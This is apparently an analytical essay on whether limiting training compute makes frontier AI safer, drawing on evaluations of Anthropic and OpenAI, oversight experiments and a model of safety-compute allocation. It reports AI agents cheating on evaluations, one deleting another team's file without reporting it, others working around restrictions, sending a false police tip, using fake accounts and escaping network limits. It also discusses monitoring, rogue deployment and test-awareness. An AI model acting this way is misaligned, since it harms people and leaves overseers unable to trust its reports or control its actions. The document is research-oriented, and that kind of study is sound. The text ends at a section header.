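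Kaplan went further, writing that algorithmic progress had been so fast that total training compute is now a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it doesn't limit the pace of its research. If he is right, a company could promise to stay below that figure without giving up much.

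The word "most" allows for exceptions, which may include the strongest models, and people disagree about how large those exceptions are. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training runs, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having used more. Nesov thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5. On this reading, the disclosure mainly concerns smaller models, including several earlier versions of Opus. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for some of those and lowered the estimate after the announcement.

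Nesov also gives a hypothetical example in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods found since then have cut the compute needed to a third. A developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5 today, and more to match Fable 5.2. Anthropic has not published compute figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot confirm how much Fable 5 took.

McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. He also used the information to support lowering the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. He said the change might affect Anthropic more than most, since it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anthropic benefits from being thought efficient, but the disclosure is somewhat more credible because it was used to argue for tighter rules on the company's own models.

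### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better methods matter even more if AI helps to find them. The evaluator METR examined this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not test the unreleased models itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

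The public part of the evidence rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's main analysis found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

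The apparent acceleration also depends on which models and dates are compared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Including unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible. But Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper. The industry as a whole was not slow in that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top ECI score's rate of increase almost doubled in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared.

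In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

Anthropic's training runs may have kept growing, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the pace to double.

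METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. METR calls this judgement very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the share. Tadepalli argues that 80% is too high. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a reason to buy more compute to test them, and that compute also contributes to the speed-up. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli and METR can both be right about training runs, because the extra compute Tadepalli describes goes into experiments.

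For the overall pace to double without faster growth in training compute, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. In the earlier example, compute and methods each contributed a threefold gain a year, so doubling the pace meant 81-fold growth in effective compute a year. If training compute still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold in a year, which used to take three years. Cotra uses similar reasoning to estimate that methods at Anthropic are improving two to three times as fast as before. If the earlier rate was Ho and colleagues' sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in compute would now delay a company by five to eight months instead of 15. This range is rough because Anthropic redacted the information that would give the real rate.

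### What a cap on training runs can delay

Compute still matters. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, generating training data and RL all need a lot of it. Epoch AI expects that if companies' total compute grew more slowly, they would run fewer or smaller experiments and find it harder to discover new methods. AI assistance does not remove this constraint. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program. Now they try far more ideas, and each one needs compute to test.

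A cap on single training runs leaves those machines free for other work. According to You, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed. At 30% of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 93 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2 to $3, the run costs between $190 million and $280 million, or 2% to 3% of one quarter's spending. A company that capped its runs at this size could spend the rest on finding better methods, which would shorten the delay.

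The cap would still slow the company down. Suppose that without a cap its training runs would grow fourfold a year, the long-run trend for the largest models, and its methods would become six times as efficient. Effective compute would then grow 24-fold (4 × 6). If the company freezes the size of its runs, only the sixfold gain remains. Since log 6 / log 24 is 0.56, the company would make about seven months' progress in a year. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share of progress that comes from methods somewhat higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%, in which case the cap would slow the company less. Faster research would also reduce the slowdown. In the 81-fold example, methods supply three quarters of the growth, so freezing training compute would remove only the remaining quarter.

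A fixed cap delays the largest models most. It also holds back methods that work best at large scale and any abilities that appear only in very large models. It has little effect on a model that already fits under the limit, and it cannot stop that model's successors from improving through better data, RL or algorithms. To slow those improvements, a company would have to restrict its total research compute.

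The level of the cap therefore matters a great deal. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have changed most of the Claude models of 2026, but it could affect the next one. Nesov guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic has postponed will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 15 times the limit. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, Anthropic would need about 18 months to build an equally capable model under the cap. If its methods are now improving two to three times as fast, it would need six to nine months.

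## Are less capable models easier to control?

Using fewer chips does not by itself make a model obedient, but the weaker model that results could still be safer, either because it does less damage when it misbehaves or because it misbehaves less often. There is fairly good evidence that weaker models do less damage. The evidence on how often models misbehave is mixed, and most of it cannot separate the effect of compute from the effect of training methods.

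A stronger model can do more total damage than a weak one even if it misbehaves less often. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak model misbehaves in 8% of its tasks and does $1,000 of damage each time, while a stronger model misbehaves in 0.8% and does $100,000 of damage each time. Over 1,000 tasks, the weak model would cause 80 incidents and $80,000 of damage, while the stronger model would cause 8 incidents and $800,000 of damage.

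*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI work needs and how much people achieve. A developer can narrow this gap by keeping its model weak, so that the model needs less oversight, or by getting better at understanding and correcting it. Only better understanding and correction would still help once the developer builds a stronger model.

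### How much damage a weaker model can do

The best evidence on damage comes from METR, the nonprofit that measured Anthropic's pace of progress. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic had argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's previous rating was "very low". Anthropic makes several separate claims: that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if they were.

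Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

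METR's review was fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says in a heading that METR questions the method but affirms that risk is low. For a company deciding whether to hold back, the reason the risk is low matters more than the rating itself. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, a company that builds a more capable model loses that protection and has to replace it with safeguards or training that METR did not find convincing. A company that kept its models at their present ability would keep the protection.

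METR relied partly on this reason in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which cited the "limited capabilities" of Claude Opus 4, a much weaker model than Anthropic's best in 2026. The argument becomes harder to make with each new generation of models. METR assesses ability and motive separately, and by June 2026 it thought that AI agents inside companies plausibly had enough of both for a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission.

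A stronger model may also be better at hiding what it does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that more capable models may cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often than before. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models were getting harder to oversee.

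### Supervising a stronger model

People cannot read everything that AI agents write, so developers increasingly use one model to check another. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well this works when the overseer is the weaker of the two. They treated oversight as a game and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used for chess. In the standard Elo formula, the weaker player's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the ratings:

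P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The weaker player wins 36% of the time at a gap of 100 points, 24% at 200, and 9% at 400.

However, a model's general ability only partly determines how good it is at oversight. Engels and colleagues found that a model's skill at a particular oversight game rises with its general ability only within a certain range. Below that range the model cannot play properly, and above it more ability stops helping. A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore be a small disadvantage in one game and a large one in another.

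The researchers also considered a chain of overseers. A developer uses a model it trusts to check a slightly stronger one, then uses that model to check the next. They calculated how many links would give the best chance of success, and applied the method to four games with a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
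| Wargames | 9.4% |

In Debate, models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that the other model has hidden in a program. The success rates fell further for stronger systems. These games are simplified, so the percentages are a poor guide to the chance of catching a real model. But the general pattern supports limiting compute, because the overseer is more likely to succeed when the step from one model to the next is smaller.

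How much a compute limit helps depends on which models it affects. If a company delays its next model and uses its best existing models as monitors, the capability gap between the monitors and the models they check stays small. If it makes all its models weaker, its monitors get worse too, and the gap may not shrink at all. A compute limit doesn't make human reviewers less capable, so weaker models are easier for them to check.

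### Do larger models misbehave more?

Early experiments suggested that less capable models are easier to control. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on 154 sets of questions written by a language model. Some questions tested for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, by opening with a short biography that revealed the user's opinions. Larger models more often gave the answer the user seemed to favour, and the largest did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and AI research. Larger models were also more likely to say that they wanted to acquire resources or to keep their goals from being changed.

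These were answers to multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the answer in favor of gaining resources may never try to get any. The sycophancy could also have a fairly innocent explanation, since a larger model is better at predicting text, and so at predicting what someone with a given biography would agree with. Developers have changed the later stages of training a great deal since 2022, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

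Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied behaviour rather than answers in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents in simulations with a reward that only roughly matched the real goal. In one simulation, the agents controlled some of the cars near a motorway. The real goal was short journeys, but the agents were rewarded for high average speed. Small networks let cars merge from the slip road, but larger ones learned to block it, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast and left the merging cars stuck. This change came suddenly as the networks grew. Anthropic similarly warns, among the limitations of its risk report, that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

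This experiment shows most clearly how compute could cause misbehaviour. A more capable agent is better at finding behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour its designers never meant to reward. But the fault lay in the reward, and if it had matched the real goal, a more capable agent would have produced shorter journeys.

Larger models might also go wrong in a different way from small ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that make no sense. They split a model's error into two parts:

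error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter when it repeats the task. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, but has a variance of 100 and an incoherence of 1. Both have the same total error, but the first looks more like a model with a wrong goal, and the second like one that is unreliable.

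The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became, on every task and with every frontier model the researchers measured. Model size had no such consistent effect, since larger models tended to become more coherent on easy tasks but not on hard ones. So the study does not support the idea that a larger model is bound to pursue a wrong goal more systematically, nor does it show that larger models are safer. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so a large model can be more incoherent than a small one while making far fewer mistakes. A random mistake can also do serious harm if the model has an important job.

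### Cheating in recent models

Reward hacking, where a model gets a good result by cheating, is the behaviour researchers now measure most often. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a chess experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade told models to win against a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs and never won fairly. The earlier and weaker o1-preview tried to hack it in 36% of 123 runs.

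That is weak evidence that stronger models cheat more, because OpenAI changed much more than the amount of compute between the two models, and later results do not continue the trend. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where models must find a hidden piece of data without breaking certain rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the monitor may have missed some attempts. Across developers, more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, have a substantial effect on cheating.

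The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates, based on 475 runs per model, of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With that many runs, chance alone could easily explain differences of two or three percentage points, so the rates show no visible change across these three successive OpenAI models.

The largest differences so far come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами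 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds results for several more models.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

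In these results, weaker models did not consistently behave better. OpenAI's strongest model cheated the least of all the models, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a line that Google designs to be fast and cheap, cheated almost 80 times as often. Anthropic's two models scored the same, although Fable is more capable.

Small models can cause trouble outside tests as well. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model from Anthropic's smallest line, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. Haiku's limited ability may have kept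 the harm small, but Anthropic still took two months to detect and report what it had done, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate compute

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra differ in almost everything, including their data, their RL tasks and the effort their developers put into stopping them from cheating. Developers rarely publish the compute behind individual models, so outsiders cannot plot cheating against compute. A company with more money for training may also have more for safety work, in which case its large models could behave well for reasons unrelated to their size.

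RL is probably a large part of the explanation. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misbehaviour. More RL could therefore make a model's behaviour worse if the tasks are badly designed, or better if they are well designed. A developer might get a better-behaved model by cutting its RL compute, but it might get the same improvement by fixing the tasks, without giving up any capability.

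The difficulty of the test matters too. Palisade's models had no fair way to win, and AISI's most persistent cheater was working on a task that a configuration error had made impossible. If models cheat mainly when they are stuck, a strong model will look honest on ordinary tasks because it can do them. It might behave much worse on tasks beyond its ability, which its developer will eventually give it.

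Models may also behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. METR raised this concern in March 2026 in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It came up again after Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 AISI test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly worries that training may have taught models to game the tests that companies publish.

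### An experiment that could

To measure the effect of compute, a developer would have to train models that differ only in compute. It might use 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, with the same data mix, RL tasks and safety training. Training three models at each level would show how much the results vary by chance. The twelve runs would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of a 10²⁶ run. At the prices used earlier for a 10²⁶ run, pretraining would cost roughly $60 million to $90 million. That is a lot for a university, but a large AI company could afford it and may already train such a series to fit its scaling laws.

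RL is hard to hold constant, because a larger model usually learns more from the same tasks. The developer could give every model the same number of RL tasks or train them all to the same score. It would be best to do both. Giving them the same number of tasks would show what happens when a company changes only the size of its pretraining run. Training them to the same score would come closer to showing whether size matters once the models are equally good at the tasks.

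The developer should also train a second set of models with flawed RL tasks. It could then see whether a tenfold cut in compute or a better set of tasks does more to reduce cheating. If better tasks help much more, a company that wants well-behaved models should focus on improving its tasks, and the case for a compute limit would have to rest on reducing damage or gaining time.

Each model would need two kinds of test, one with the same tasks for every model and one with tasks that the model being tested can solve honestly about half the time. Both should resemble real work as closely as possible. To distinguish a cheating rate of 4% from one of 8%, the developer would need about 550 runs per model, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer should also record how serious each incident was. METR, for example, rates incidents by how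 far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and by how deceptive it was.

Even a clear result would hold only for the sizes tested. Cheating might not increase between 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP but still increase at 10²⁷, as the sudden change in the motorway simulation suggests. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones.

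## Does slowing down help or hurt safety research?

A delay makes the next model easier to control only if somebody uses the time to learn how. Supporters of restraint expect safety researchers to get further before that model arrives. Opponents expect them to get less done, because a company that slows down may lose the frontier models, compute and revenue that its safety research depends on. The two sides are arguing about different halves of one product:

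safety work done before the next model = rate of work × time available

Suppose a company lengthens the time between two models from six months to nine. If its safety researchers keep working at the same rate, they get 50% more done before the next model. If the slowdown cuts their rate by a third, they get as much done as they would have without the delay (2/3 × 9 = 6 months of work at the old rate), and if it cuts their rate further, they get less done. Their rate could also rise if they take over machines that the company had been using to build more capable models.

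### The case for more time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, starts from the claim that "safety progress takes time". If a developer never has enough time to make one generation of AI safe before it builds the next, it will eventually fail. Carlsmith expects AI to do much of the research on controlling AI, since human researchers are scarce and slow, but how long the AI has to work still matters. Anyone who accepts that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but still rejects slowing down, has no plan for that case.

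Extra chips and staff cannot replace all of the time that safety research needs. Some of the work has to happen in order. A team finds a flaw, changes the training, and trains the model again before it learns whether the change worked. Rare failures may show up only after months of use. Anthropic took two months to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police. Outside reviews also take time, and METR spent eleven weeks assessing the pace of progress at Anthropic. If a company releases a new generation every few months, such a review may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

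### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has argued that slowing down can hurt safety research, because researchers need large models to study the problems that appear only in them, and because a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do that research.

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who then led a safety research group at Anthropic, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" until AI can replace human researchers. The essay gives his own views, not company policy. He argues that Anthropic would lose most of its chance to contribute if it could not find enough compute, botched a large pretraining run or missed an important new method. He also wants safety methods that are cheap enough for Anthropic to sell its models widely, partly to "keep ourselves viable as a business". He adds that a company at the frontier can show its rivals that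 strict safety standards are affordable.

Bowman made his argument on the condition that Anthropic's safety rules came first. In 2024 those rules included a promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. He also wanted the company to prepare for a pause of unknown length, since good preparation might let it survive a pause that would otherwise ruin it financially. Anthropic has since replaced its promise to pause with narrower ones, so the condition now limits his argument less.

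Safety researchers' need for frontier models is a better argument against falling behind than against pausing. A company that pauses keeps its best model and can keep studying it. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a company slows down only for as long as it stays ahead, from "dropping out of the race", where it accepts that others will pass it. In the first case, safety researchers keep their access to frontier models. In the second, they could use more of their company's resources, but they would eventually be studying models older than the most dangerous ones. If rivals are usually only months behind, as Amodei says, a company could not burn a lead for long.

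Researchers can also study a frontier model without working for its developer, as AISI and Gray Swan did when they tested for cheating. However, outsiders usually cannot retrain a model or watch a behaviour develop during training, and research that needs this access depends on having a developer at the frontier that cares about safety.

### Where the freed compute goes

A company that cuts capability research frees up some of its compute. Whether its safety research speeds up or slows down depends largely on what the company does with that compute.

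- It can leave them idle. Safety researchers get more time and nothing else, while the company pays for machines that earn nothing.
- It can use them to serve customers, which brings in revenue and so answers part of Bowman's worry. Anthropic would probably find buyers. It told investors that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Sales might fall later if rivals released better models.
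- It can give them to safety, either for experiments or for monitoring, whose cost at OpenAI is the subject of Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).
- If the limit covers only training runs, it can use them to look for better training methods, which would shorten the delay.

Safety research uses so little compute that a modest cut elsewhere could greatly expand it. If Anthropic moved a tenth of its other research compute to safety, safety's share would rise from about 6% to 15.4%. If progress is proportional to compute to the power of 0.45, as in the formula given earlier, capability research would slow by less than 5%, losing about two and a half weeks of progress a year. Safety researchers might struggle to use that much extra compute, though, since many of their projects need people and ideas more than chips.

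### Should customers or capability research pay?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of this choice. In the model, one company goes through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

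The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its chance of happening in a given month is the hazard:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

- State risk is the danger of having a model of a given capability around for a month. Slower progress means more months at each level, and therefore more of this risk.
- Step risk is the danger of moving up to a stronger model, however long the move takes.
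- S is the stock of safety knowledge. A month of safety research at the normal 5% share adds 0.086 to it, which lowers all later hazard by about 8%.

If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

Calendar time has a large role in the model. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns some things simply by studying the models it has in use. The other half depends on the square root of the safety share:

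learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

Doubling the safety share speeds up learning by only 21%. Over six months, that adds about as much knowledge as five more weeks at the old share.

A regulator then picks the split of compute that minimizes H, within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise overtake the company.

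If customers give up all the extra compute and the shares stay constant, safety research can grow from 5% to 14.8% of the total, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the compute early works better. The best rule Gan tested that takes the extra compute from customers starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and brings the share back down to 5% by the midpoint of capability development. This lowers the probability to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the extra safety research removes almost half of the total hazard.

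Capability research keeps its 50% share throughout, so no AI system is delayed. In this model, a developer can get most of the benefit that people hope for from slowing down without doing so.

The percentages come from judgement, not measurement. The 75% is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also put the risk at 40% under stricter safety rules. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. If a year of safety work would achieve less, the benefit would be smaller. The baseline also assumes that early lessons still apply to much stronger models, that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, that the regulator can see and enforce the split, and that no rival reacts to it.

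### Why cutting capability research adds so little

Gan then lets the regulator take compute from capability research as well. With the 11.5% limit on lost services, this lowers the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.91 percentage points, from 51.0% to 50.1%. Moving a given amount of compute from capability research to safety still removes about 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because it also delays the later, more dangerous models. The small drop is therefore not evidence that slowing down does nothing for safety.

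But the delay also hurts customers. They wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it ends. If they can use all of that compute, their share will jump from about 35% to 95% at the end of the takeoff period, so they lose a lot of service with each month of delay. In that case, at the constant split described above, customers lose 68% more service if the compute is taken from capability research than if it is taken from them directly. A regulator that can allow only a small loss of service then gets more safety by taking compute directly from customers.

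If customers cannot use the released compute, delay is cheaper, and the best plan cuts some capability research. These cuts produce the 0.91-point gain, which is small because early, customer-funded safety research has already provided most of the available benefit.

The size of the allowance matters a great deal, as the probabilities of catastrophe under the best rules show:

| Services customers may lose | Customers pay for everything | Research cuts allowed, customers can use all released compute | Research cuts allowed, customers can use none of it |
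|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The 11.5% allowance is a policy choice, and a regulator facing a 51% chance of catastrophe seems to have little reason to stop at that figure. With the largest allowance in the table, cutting capability research lowers the risk by a further 9 to 16 percentage points.

Where extra safety compute should come from also depends on how the developer already divides its compute. When capability research takes more than 64%, it becomes the better source regardless of what customers can use, because losing one percentage point of compute then slows it less. Anthropic may be above that threshold. Its filing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes from those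 accounts that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% also includes free users and internal use, so the research share could still be below 64%.

The result also depends on how much customers value their last unit of compute. If the value of extra compute falls quickly as they get more, taking a lot away hurts them more, which strengthens the case for cutting research. In one variant with this assumption, where customers cannot use the released compute, cutting research lowers the risk by 13 points even under the 11.5% allowance.

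In Gan's model, the benefit of slowing down also depends heavily on where the freed compute goes. Gan's figures for the constant split imply that taking one percentage point of compute from capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.35 percentage points if that compute sits idle or serves customers, and by about 1.8 points, five times as much, if it goes to safety researchers. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, a slowdown that leaves compute idle increases the risk, because people spend longer around dangerous models and learn little in that time.

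### Delay early or late?

A company that can delay for only one month has to decide when to do it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists an argument for saving the delay until later, though it otherwise favours taking slowdowns seriously. The argument is that if safety work is most useful just before dangerous AI arrives, a developer should get as close to that point as possible, then stop and do the work.

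Safety research done later may be more useful because researchers can study models that are more like the dangerous ones, and AI can do much of the research. Bowman's plan depends on a middle period of "making the AI systems do our homework", when models can greatly speed up research but people can still roughly follow what they do. He warns that this period may end abruptly.

Early safety research protects against everything that comes later. In Gan's example, a quarter of the hazard at full speed falls in the first half of capability development and three quarters in the second. A month of safety research at the start lowers all of it by 8%, while a month at the midpoint can lower only the remaining three quarters. The later month would have to be a third more productive to remove as much hazard (1 / 0.75 = 1.33), which is plausible with help from AI. But a delay at the midpoint also means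 an extra month with a more dangerous model. When the regulator cuts capability research, most of the cuts come near the start under the best rules.

Early safety research loses some of this advantage if its lessons stop applying. In one variant, Gan assumes that what researchers know at the start gives only half as much protection by the end. Rising productivity also favours later work, but safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the takeoff period before the best plan could shift compute from customers to safety over time.

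The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the model starts when AI can already automate coding. "Early" in the model is therefore probably near the beginning of Bowman's homework period. Amodei likewise thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little. A delay looks most valuable once AI can do useful safety research but before it becomes too dangerous to keep running.

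Time becomes more valuable once AI speeds up research. Suppose AI triples the speed of both capability and safety research. The gap between models shrinks from six months to two, and researchers still complete the same amount of the safety work that AI accelerates (3 × 2 = 6). But work that AI cannot speed up, such as watching for rare failures in real use, gets two months instead of six. Delaying the next model by four months would restore the original time for that work and triple the amount of other safety research done between models.

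A developer that waits to slow down may not recognise the right moment to do it. At the doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic, a month's delay allows about as much progress as two months did before.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Extra time and compute help only if safety researchers get them. Gan assumes a regulator who can ensure this, whereas OpenAI made a voluntary promise. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised this work 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

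OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, less than a year later. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more between reviews. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

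Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total compute has tripled every year since, as its spending has, 20% of the 2023 amount was about 0.7% of the total three years later (20% / 27).

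OpenAI later told US senators that it was still keeping the commitment, and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The four-year pledge runs until July 2027, so OpenAI may still meet it as written. But the Superalignment team got less compute than its members had expected.

This case complicates the argument that safety research needs a company at the frontier. OpenAI had frontier models, a lot of compute and growing revenue, but its safety researchers still ran short of compute. They published experiments on using a weak model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back their more ambitious ideas. A slowdown would have given them more time, but not more compute unless managers had decided to give them more.

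A new pledge would face the same counting problem. Anthropic's 6% estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and the company says it plans its compute as a whole rather than by workload. Before it could promise to double the safety share, it would have to decide which work counts as safety and keep records that others could check.

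## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training twice and Anthropic did so once, after their AI agents had broken into or contacted outside computer systems without permission. These pauses are the closest thing yet to a test of whether a developer makes its AI safer by limiting its own training. Both companies used the pauses to fix specific weaknesses, and some of the fixes seem to have helped. But about a month after OpenAI announced its first round of fixes, another of its models got past its network restrictions. Neither company's releases slowed noticeably.

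### OpenAI's first pause

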